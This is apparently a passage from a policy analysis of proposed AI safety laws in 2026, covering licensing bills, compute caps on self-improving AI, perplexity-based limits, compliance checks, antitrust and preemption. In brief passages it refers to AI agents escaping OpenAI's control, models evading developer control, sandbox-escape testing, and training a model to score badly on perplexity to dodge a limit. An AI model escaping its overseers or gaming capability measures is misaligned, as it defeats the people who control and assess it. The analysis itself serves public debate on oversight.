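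The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would give the government a narrower power. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a judge to order the block, according to Neely's *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026).

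A judge is a useful check on officials who might want to punish a company for political reasons, and American judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The word "imminent" is more of a problem, because a model that can help design a pathogen may pose no imminent risk when it is released if nobody has tried to use it that way yet. The draft would also give evaluators 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk, which is longer than the whole attack on Hugging Face lasted. Hashim considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and warns that passing it could prevent stronger regulation. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

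If officials halt Larch-4 by mistake, every business that depends on it loses it at once, including the medical supplier with the diagnostic assistant. Delaying when the danger is real lets the agents keep running. An order that expires after two weeks unless a judge extends it would limit the damage from a mistaken halt. But officials can't use an emergency power until someone notices the emergency, and OpenAI has said it learned of its agents' escape from the victim.

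### Why SB 1047 failed

California's SB 1047 was the best-known early attempt to stop dangerous releases by law, though it did not create a licence. Under the bill, a developer had to write a safety protocol, secure the model and be able to shut down every copy it controlled before training a covered model. Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The developer could not proceed with that use or release if there was an "unreasonable risk" of such harm.

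The developer made that judgement itself, and the attorney general could sue if the judgement was badly wrong. If a violation led to deaths or other serious harm, the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For Larch-4, the maximum for a first violation would be $37 million.

ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, objected in *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (2024) to the bill's shutdown requirements and its duty on data centres to monitor customers who might be training large models. Developers of open-weight models feared being held liable for how other people used their models. Legislators weakened the bill in response and, among other changes, dropped a requirement that developers certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

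Newsom vetoed SB 1047. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on better evidence. He also worried that a law covering only the largest models would give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills have failed and modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law.

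In 2024, four US senators proposed a framework for federal oversight of frontier AI hardware, development and deployment, described in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* from Sen. Jack Reed's office. They suggested licences for release, but Congress did not act on the idea.

Two of the obstacles to SB 1047 are smaller now, because legislators can point to real break-ins and several large developers have asked for regulation. But a company would still have trouble predicting what a court would call an unreasonable risk.

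### The three federal bills

The FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the three current bills, began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft's first title covers frontier developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft also included earlier bills on subjects such as cybersecurity, education and fraud. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos had motivated her to support the draft.

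On 23 July Obernolte introduced the frontier part as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, with Trahan among the cosponsors, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. A policy director at AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduced. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

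Two rivals appeared in the first week of December. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released the draft text of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day, in a press release that Targeted News Service carried. Hashim and colleagues report that all three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ mainly in who tests a model and what it has to pass:

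| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Schiff | Trahan | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| What the model must pass | Approval before release | No binding federal safety standard | Federal safety standards |
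| Are tests required before internal use? | Licence applies at release | No general federal requirement to pass | Yes |

Schiff's MONITOR bill is the only one of the three with a full licensing regime. Under the bill, an independent verification organization would assess Larch-4, and Larch could not release the model until the regulator approved. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had already called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions. The bill makes clear who bears the burden of proof, but a licence for release does not by itself cover a model that Larch only uses internally.

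The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies on verification instead of licensing models. It uses the same 10^26 FLOP threshold as the state laws, then sorts developers by size. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish and follow a safety framework, and hire an auditor every year to check that it does. A "very large" developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also have a verification organization assess whether its precautions are good enough.

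Under this scheme, the government licenses the verifiers. It must revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier has verified turn out to lack acceptable precautions, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This gives the verifier a reason to report bad news, which is missing when a developer simply hires and pays its own auditor. But a rich laboratory with no sales would escape both tiers. Officials could only raise the thresholds, so they could not extend the law to a small but dangerous model.

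The July text also defines precautions as "good enough" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the size and probability of both. Suppose Larch-4 has a 0.5% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, for an expected loss of $5 billion. It would pass if its expected benefits were $10 billion and fail if they were $4 billion. But Larch and its customers would receive most of the benefits, while the risk would fall on people with no connection to the company.

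Under the July version, officials would have 180 days after enactment to write rules for safety frameworks and verifiers. The frameworks and the first compliance audits would be due after a year. The maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. For Larch, with revenue of $3 billion a year, that is about an eighth of its revenue for as long as a violation lasts, a far stronger deterrent than SB 53's one-off penalty. Any loss of control over a frontier model would also count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt.

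The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside Larch to test Larch-4 both before staff use it and before release. The model would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block its release if it seemed unacceptably dangerous. Violations would bring civil penalties. Officials could use the emergency power against models that pose what Rep. Sara Jacobs calls "a serious and immediate danger" (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Jacobs's office, 2026).

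Hashim and colleagues call SAFE the strongest of the three, and its coverage of internal use supports that view. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, so if Congress passed the bill in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028. By comparison, AI models took eight months to go from first beating AISI's small test network to beating its hardest one. The government needs time to hire evaluators and write standards. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power would begin almost immediately, so in the meantime the government could halt a dangerous model before defining what counts as a safe one.

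A separate group of senators was negotiating its own bill in September. The bill would impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block unsafe models, though companies could challenge a block in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the negotiators disagreed about who should test the models.

Unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new one. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), but President Trump could still veto a licensing law.

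### China's review before public release

China already has something close to a licence for release. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This is formally a filing, but in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept it before launching.

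A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks that companies should test for, in five groups. The first covers content that violates "core socialist values". The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. A national standard with similar requirements replaced it in November 2025.

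If Larch wanted to launch Larch-4 in China, it would prepare a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Larch-4 would have to give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of at least 1,000 of these questions. It would also have to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. Officials also run their own tests. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that one company failed its first review, received no clear explanation, and needed months to pass.

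These tests mainly concern content. The 2024 standard tells companies to pay attention to deception, self-replication, malware and biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these. A model could pass every question about politics and still be able to hack into a bank. The rules also exempt research and internal use that involves no service to the Chinese public, so they would not have applied to an accident like the one at OpenAI.

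The Chinese system shows that a government can review models in large numbers. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier, which is some evidence that an approval requirement need not cripple an industry. But finding out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen takes much longer than marking 1,000 answers.

### The comparison with medicines

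Supporters of licences often compare frontier models with medicines, and the FDA has a version of all three powers. A company must submit its plans before it tests a new drug on people, and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. It needs approval before it sells the drug. The health secretary can suspend a drug immediately if it is an "imminent hazard", as Joseph Califano did in 1977 with the diabetes drug phenformin.

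The FDA's history also shows why it matters whether a company may sell a product if the regulator does not act. Under a 1938 law, a company could normally sell a new drug 60 days after applying if the agency did not object. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly asked the company behind thalidomide for more data, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, but it never went on general sale in the United States. In 1962 Congress made companies wait for the agency's approval and prove that their drugs worked.

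Medicines are easier to license because regulators agree on how to test them. In a randomised trial, researchers compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't. If none of the patients taking the drug suffers a particular side effect, there is a simple estimate of how common it could still be, with 95% confidence:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of patients

If a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect in 3,000 patients, the rate is probably below one in 1,000. Testers can't measure the risk of catastrophe from the AI model Larch-4 this way, because they can't repeat its release 3,000 times. They can measure some of the steps towards a catastrophe, such as hacking a network or helping a novice in a laboratory, but they have to estimate the rest.

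A drug stays the same after approval, but Larch-4 would keep changing, so a licence would have to define which changes need a new review. The July FRONTIER text tries to do this with the term "substantial modification", which includes releasing the weights or adding a feature that calls for a new risk assessment. The FDA also approves a drug for particular conditions, whereas almost every use of a general-purpose model would be "off-label", or outside the approved uses.

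The burden of proof in drug regulation suits AI better. Larch knows far more about Larch-4 than any official, so it makes sense for Larch to produce the evidence. The gradual expansion of drug trials is also worth copying. A regulator could approve a limited release before a general one, much as Anthropic gave Mythos to trusted partners first. The FDA's benefit-risk test fits less well, because a cancer patient who accepts a dangerous drug hopes it will cure them, but a bystander killed in an epidemic that a model helped cause gets nothing in return.

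### The case against licensing

Opponents argue that licences protect established companies. Delay is probably a bigger problem for newcomers than the direct cost. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million, that is about 5% of what Larch spends on the training run for Larch-4. But during a review, OpenAI can keep selling its existing models, while a company whose only model is under review has nothing to sell. Binding review deadlines and narrow coverage would both help. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the July FRONTIER bill, defended the bill in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office on the ground that it spares smaller companies. This defence gets weaker as falling prices bring more companies above a fixed threshold.

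A related worry is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, and many people suspected he wanted to keep out competitors. Thomas Massie, an outgoing Republican congressman, said on X that technology executives write the laws that regulate them and fund the politicians who pass them, according to Newsweek. Anthropic's draft is a fair example of what he describes. But developers have even more influence under the current system, in which they write their own safety frameworks. A licensing agency could at least publish the reasons for its decisions and stop its reviewers from taking jobs at the companies they review.

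How long developers wait for a review depends on how many models need one. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. If each laboratory submitted six important versions a year and each review occupied one team for four weeks, the reviews would take 120 weeks of team time a year, which three teams could handle. If the law covered the 200 or more models that Epoch AI expects above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, the same three teams would need several years to review them all.

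Open-weight models limit what blocking a model can achieve. If the United States blocked Larch-4 because of its hacking ability, a foreign developer might publish the weights of a similar model within months, and American defenders would have lost the chance to use Larch-4 to prepare. This is a good reason to give defenders early access during a review. Since nobody can recall published weights, the standard for publishing them should be stricter than the standard for selling access to a model.

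The hardest objection to answer is that there is no agreed definition of what counts as safe. A software industry association complained in 2025 that the bill that became SB 53 was "untethered to measurable standards", according to Kiowa County Press. This problem would be more serious for a licence, because without a clear standard an official could refuse a model for almost any reason, including a political one. SAFE would require the government to write standards, but the officials writing them would face the same gaps in scientific knowledge as everyone else.

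Governments could start with a few narrow licence conditions that testers can check. For example, a developer could not release a model if a competent team with a week and $50,000 could get it to give detailed help with a dangerous pathogen. The developer could not run agents with hacking skills unless outside testers had tried and failed to get out of the sandbox. Passing would not prove that a model was safe, but the developer would know in advance what it had to do, and an official refusing a licence would have to name the condition it had failed.

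## Limits on computing power and on the pace of development

A licensing agency reviews one model at a time, so each review is useful only if it finishes before the next model arrives. Several proposals from late 2026 would instead limit how fast developers may advance, mainly to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their successors. If Larch-5 could design its successor in a month, and each later model could do the same, Larch-5 would be several generations out of date by the end of a three-month laboratory study. Larch could develop all these models without releasing them, so a licence for release would not apply.

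State Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the main California bill on the subject, fears "explosive growth in capabilities that would blow through our ability to control it", as quoted in Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026).

### How much AI research AI already does

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, as the monthly doubling in OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents suggests. But faster coding does not speed up everything else. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%.

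A standard formula from computer engineering shows why:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work not sped up + share sped up ÷ speed-up on that share)

If AI makes half of Larch's research ten times faster, the whole process becomes only 1.8 times faster. If AI does the same for 90% of the work, the process becomes 5.3 times faster. The largest gains may therefore come late, when AI takes over the last slow steps, such as deciding which experiments to run.

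Nobody knows when that will happen. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date is May 2027, and his co-authors' medians are later that year. Newsweek reports that Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, says full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027 but stresses the uncertainty. These people all favour regulation, and outsiders have little data to check their forecasts against.

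### The two limits in SB 27

Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December. Its main limits would apply to "very large frontier developers" from 1 April 2027. According to Lifland and colleagues, these are companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past 12 months and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Becker expects the bill to cover the five fastest-moving laboratories, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

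The first limit is a cap on the share of computing power that a developer devotes to research:

research share = operations used for frontier AI research and development ÷ all the developer's operations

Research and development includes training models, running experiments and running AI agents that help with either. Becker has left the maximum share blank for now, so suppose legislators set it at 40%. Suppose also that Larch spends $2 billion a year on research and runs 200,000 identical, equally busy chips. If it uses 120,000 of them (60%) for research, it must move 40,000 to other work.

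From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could also require a minimum share for safety. If it chose 10%, Larch's chips might change like this:

| Use | Chips now | Chips under both rules |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 120,000 | 80,000 |
| Serving customers | 70,000 | 100,000 |
| Safety | 10,000 | 20,000 |

Larch could instead keep all 120,000 research chips by expanding its total to 300,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the extra 100,000 would cost about $1.75 billion a year, though Larch could earn some of this back by serving more customers.

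Because the cap is a percentage, research computing can still grow as total computing power grows. If Larch's total computing power triples each year, cutting the research share from 60% to 40% sets its research computing back by about four and a half months. After that, research computing grows as fast as before unless the state lowers the cap again. The emergency office could do so when it reviews both main limits, which it would do every quarter.

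A percentage cap also treats companies unequally. A laboratory with no customers might use 95% of its chips for research. To comply, it would have to leave more than half of its chips idle, rent them out or use them for safety work, while an established company could serve more customers instead. According to Mowshowitz, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about such fractional caps.

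The second limit is a delay before a new model may do AI research. The delay starts when the developer last changes the weights. Until it ends, Larch may train and evaluate the model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. Larch may not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it designs or trains frontier models.

Becker has left the length of the delay blank too. Suppose it is three months, that Larch-5 takes eight months to build, and that each new model doubles the speed of research as soon as Larch may use it. Without the delay, Larch-6 would take four months. With the delay, Larch spends three months working at the old speed, which covers three-eighths of the job, then finishes the rest at double speed in two and a half months. The next models follow the same pattern:

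| Model | Months to build without the delay | Months to build with it |
|---|---|---|
| Larch-5 | 8 | 8 |
| Larch-6 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Larch-7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Larch-8 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 19 |

The delay has little effect at first but doubles the time needed for Larch-8, so it slows development most when development is fastest. Lifland and colleagues like the combination because they expect the cap to slow research immediately and the delay to matter more once AI has automated research. They hope the bill might gain a year, which they call quite optimistic. They advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, so they are not neutral.

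### Further powers and loopholes

SB 27 would also let the emergency office set other limits, potentially including limits on how fast AI capabilities grow and how advanced they may become, according to Mowshowitz. The office would first have to make certain findings and consider less burdensome options, as Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* notes. These requirements are a sensible restraint on an unusually broad power, but the office mostly handles fires and earthquakes and would need many more AI specialists to use that power well.

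Developers would have to publish monthly "frontier visibility reports" on what their models can do and how the companies divide their computing power. The reports would also include surveys of staff about how much AI speeds up their work. Even if legislators removed both limits, these reports would fill a large gap in public knowledge, because SB 53's summaries of internal risk are confidential.

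The most serious loophole is that neither limit covers models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Larch-4 Mini, the small model distilled from Larch-4 in an earlier example, took only 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A similarly distilled version of Larch-5 could start doing research on its first day. Lifland and colleagues think algorithms are improving fast enough for a new model below the threshold to beat the older, larger models that a delay of several months would still allow. If they are right, the delay would achieve little. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

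A developer could also let a start-up do the research. The start-up could use Larch-5 without delay, and its work would not count towards Larch's cap. Larch might then buy the start-up or copy its methods. This gap is harder to close because many start-ups buy access to frontier models for ordinary AI work, and banning all such use would hurt companies that pose little danger.

Another problem is that the limits could begin in April only if two-thirds of legislators agreed to treat the bill as urgent. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has expressed support for new AI measures, but that does not commit him to this bill.

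### Moratoriums and federal limits

SB 11 would go further by imposing a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to Mowshowitz and KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney wrote the bill, as well as SB 813, the auditing law. His SB 13 appears to be the companion bill described in Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). That bill would have outside evaluators established by an earlier law oversee AI development continuously.

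A moratorium avoids arguments about whether a cap should be 30% or 40%, but its effect depends heavily on how it defines self-improvement. A definition that covers any use of AI to build AI would force Larch's engineers to give up the coding assistants they use every day. If the definition covers only research without human involvement, Larch could get around the moratorium by paying one engineer to click "approve". A workable definition would probably have to specify which decisions people must make themselves, such as choosing experiments or starting a large training run.

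AB 1, the bill that would put evaluators inside the large developers, is more moderate. According to Mowshowitz, it would add recursive self-improvement to the catastrophic risks that developers must assess. Newsweek reports that the emergency office could also order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release. A developer could keep automating its research until an assessment or an incident gave the state a reason to intervene.

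The SAFE AI Act, a bill in Congress, would let CAISI limit the growth of models' capabilities or of inputs such as computing power. Inputs are easier to measure, but developers can still learn to use them more efficiently. Suppose developers learn each year to achieve the same result with a third of the compute. If CAISI let the compute used in training runs only double each year, effective compute would still grow sixfold annually, compared with fifteenfold if the compute used grew fivefold. The limit would slow growth considerably without stopping it. Limits on capabilities avoid this problem but require a trustworthy measure of capability.

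Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed the most severe limit. His September bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

### The perplexity proposal

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

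Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is small if it gave the actual token a high probability and large if it did not:

loss on one token = −ln(probability the model gave to the actual token)

perplexity = e^(average loss over all tokens)

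A model with a perplexity of 6 is about as uncertain as someone choosing between six equally likely tokens. Lower numbers are better. If Larch-4 has an average loss of 1.80 and Larch-5 has 1.70, then:

Larch-4: e^1.80 ≈ 6.05

Larch-5: e^1.70 ≈ 5.47

If the laboratories had agreed on a limit of 5.5, Larch could not go below it until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

Perplexity has advantages as a limit. It usually falls smoothly during pretraining, and developers can predict it fairly well from a model's size and the amount of data. Larch could therefore see a limit approaching and stop in time, whereas its model might go from failing a hacking test to passing it between two checks. Every company would have to measure perplexity on the same text and adjust for how its model divides words into tokens, but those problems are solvable.

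On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures on this measure and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that relying on it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

The last objection seems the strongest. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or breaking into networks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. If Larch reached the perplexity limit of 5.5, it could stop pretraining and spend its money on reinforcement learning instead. The model's perplexity would stay the same or get worse while its hacking improved. Larch could also train the finished model to predict text badly.

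Laboratories could prevent that last trick by measuring the model's perplexity straight after pretraining, on text that the developer has never seen. This would not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes later. Perplexity is also a poor guide to when a model exceeds people. In 2022, Shlegeris and colleagues found that even fairly small language models were better than humans at predicting the next token, although those models could not do most human jobs.

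Altman and Brockman could reply that perplexity is only their suggested measure and that another could replace it. A combined limit would make more sense, with perplexity for pretraining, a cap on compute for reinforcement learning, and direct tests of hacking and AI research ability. It would be more complicated to negotiate, but a company would find it harder to satisfy every part while still advancing quickly.

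### Checking whether companies comply

To verify Larch's research share, an inspector needs to know how many chips Larch has and what they are doing. Counting the chips is much easier, because sellers keep records of chip purchases and data centres keep records of electricity use. Cloud companies also bill by the chip-hour, which is especially useful because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware. If Larch reports 200,000 chips but its suppliers' invoices add up to 260,000, it will need to explain the difference.

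Invoices do not show what Larch used the chips for. An agent that fixes a customer's software looks almost the same from outside as one that improves Larch's own training code. Inside the company, scheduling software records who started each job, how many chips it used and which project was billed for it. Inspectors could select jobs at random, compare the labels with the code and interview the staff. Whistleblowers would also need protection, because if Larch labels its research as "customer support", inspectors are more likely to learn of it from an engineer than from an invoice.

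Safety work is also hard to separate from capability work. Teaching Larch-5 to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. If research were capped, Larch would want to count this as safety work, and an honest auditor might agree.

SB 27 would let each developer choose how to count operations, which creates another way to cheat. Many chips can do roughly twice as many operations per second if they use less precise numbers. Suppose Larch does this for its 80,000 customer and safety chips but not for research. If its method counts every operation equally, its research share falls from 60% to 43% without a single chip changing jobs:

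120,000 ÷ (120,000 + 2 × 80,000) ≈ 43%

Counting chip-hours, with an official conversion rate for different types of chip, would be harder to manipulate.

Even a good measure needs to be checked. Lifland and colleagues point out that independent verification of the monthly reports would not start until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and that the state would have no power to audit companies in the meantime. Becker says the cost of verification is still unclear. Starting with imperfect inspections of a few data centres would be better than trusting the companies for a year and a half.

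The maximum penalty would be $1 million or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, for each violation on each day. Becker has not yet set the percentage. Without it, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion might prefer to break the cap and pay, because $1 million a day is less than 1% of that revenue.

Some research would escape all of these checks. A company could use undisclosed chips abroad, and researchers can come up with new ideas without using any chips. But those ideas would still have to be tested, and large experiments are difficult to hide from every supplier and employee.

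### Why companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to release less capable models next year, their customers could argue that the companies had conspired to sell a worse product.

Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competition itself was a danger, and that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The government has also challenged agreements to slow research. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case.

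On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Their case looks difficult if these public statements are their only evidence, because they must prove an agreement, and executives can say similar things without having made one. The law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government to regulate them. But a signed commitment to stop at a perplexity of 5.5 would be much stronger evidence of an agreement than public statements.

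Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In a November collection of expert views published by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, most antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify that companies may share test results and descriptions of dangerous incidents. It probably could not make it legally safe for companies to agree on the pace of development, since customers could still sue.

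A law like SB 27 avoids most of these antitrust problems. Each developer would obey the state instead of making a deal with its rivals, and the Supreme Court has held since 1943 that the Sherman Act does not prohibit restraints that a state itself imposes. Altman and Brockman's limits would therefore be easier to defend legally if a legislature adopted them. Officials would also answer to voters, whereas an agreement between five companies could easily protect the companies' profits as well as the public.

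### Whether to slow down

Supporters of limits argue that competition prevents companies from being as careful as they want to be. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the launch of SB 27 that "companies are not willing to risk falling behind" (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). A limit that binds all the leading companies would let each take longer over testing without losing ground to the others. It would also give researchers time to improve the tests and the methods for controlling AI agents.

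Some in the industry accept this argument. Microsoft has called for graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, wants governments to define a "safe frontier" in law in 2027. Mowshowitz reports that two OpenAI employees support SB 27 or are enthusiastic about it, though they do not speak for the company.

Slowing development delays useful models. If a more capable model would have helped to find a treatment a year sooner, patients wait an extra year for it. SB 27 would reduce this harm by letting developers sell a new model while they wait to use it for research. In the example above, the cap also gives customers 30,000 more chips, which might lower prices. A full moratorium on AI-assisted research could do much more harm, depending on how legislators define it.

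Delay does not automatically improve safety either. If companies spend an extra year improving their products and ignore the risks, the public gains little. Ending the limits suddenly could also cause a jump in capability, because Larch could immediately move its 40,000 chips back to research. The state should therefore raise a cap gradually and make each increase conditional on measures such as better containment for agents.

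Opponents also say that if California slows its own companies, somebody else will take the lead. How soon this happens depends on the size of the lead and the severity of the limits:

time until the lead disappears = current lead ÷ (1 − leader's new speed ÷ follower's speed)

Suppose Californian developers are six months ahead, roughly Epoch AI's estimate of their lead over open-weight models. If the limits slow them to two-thirds of their followers' speed, they lose that lead in 18 months, and at half speed they lose it in a year. The followers might also slow down if they depend on copying the leaders, or speed up if researchers and investors move to them.

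The objection is a good one against a strict limit that one state keeps for many years, but much weaker against a moderate limit of a year or so, provided the state uses the time to persuade others to join. Controls on chip exports could extend the state's lead, and a limit shared by several countries would make the lead less important. The objection also assumes that being first is an advantage, but if the first company to automate its research loses control of the resulting systems, the people around it could suffer before its competitors do.

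## Which government and which agency should hold the power

SB 27 would let California's emergency-services office limit how five companies use the computing power behind many of the world's leading models. Many people in Washington think no state should have that much influence over a national industry. Even people who want strict rules may doubt that an emergency office should enforce them.

### The dispute over preemption

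A valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can list what states may not regulate. If it doesn't, courts ask whether a company can obey both laws, whether the state law obstructs Congress's aims, and whether Congress meant federal law alone to govern the subject.

Suppose federal law gives Larch 72 hours to report an incident, and California gives it 24. If the federal deadline is a floor, California's stricter one survives, and Larch can obey both by reporting within 24 hours. If it is a ceiling, California's deadline is void. Congress can also override the state deadline without setting one of its own, which would leave Larch with no deadline.

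In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for something close to that last option, a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that specifically regulate AI. The Senate removed it from the budget bill on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because the vote came after a compromise on a five-year version had collapsed. But many Republican governors and attorneys general had objected to losing their powers without a federal standard in return.

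President Trump then tried to pressure the states without going through Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their grants.

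An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law is unconstitutional or conflicts with existing federal law. States could also challenge the funding conditions. Congress controls federal spending, and the Supreme Court requires grant conditions to be clear and related to the grant's purpose. A state could argue that a broadband programme has little to do with safety frameworks.

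Nobody seems to have sued over the frontier laws in California, New York or Illinois. The court cases so far concern other rules. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company also sued Colorado in April 2026 over the state's AI Act (Simpson, *xAI v. Bonta*). It has challenged Minnesota's ban on nudification tools too, and the Justice Department filed in support of the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). A federal proposal in July specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

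In Congress, the June 2026 draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would, for three years, override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cites a document from Trahan's office saying the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized". The draft itself makes no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objected that the draft would turn a floor into a "federal ceiling".

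Stan reports that a Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws. The federal bills released in December would leave stronger state laws in place. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the differences between states to persist under the new Congress, though a federal standard has become more likely.

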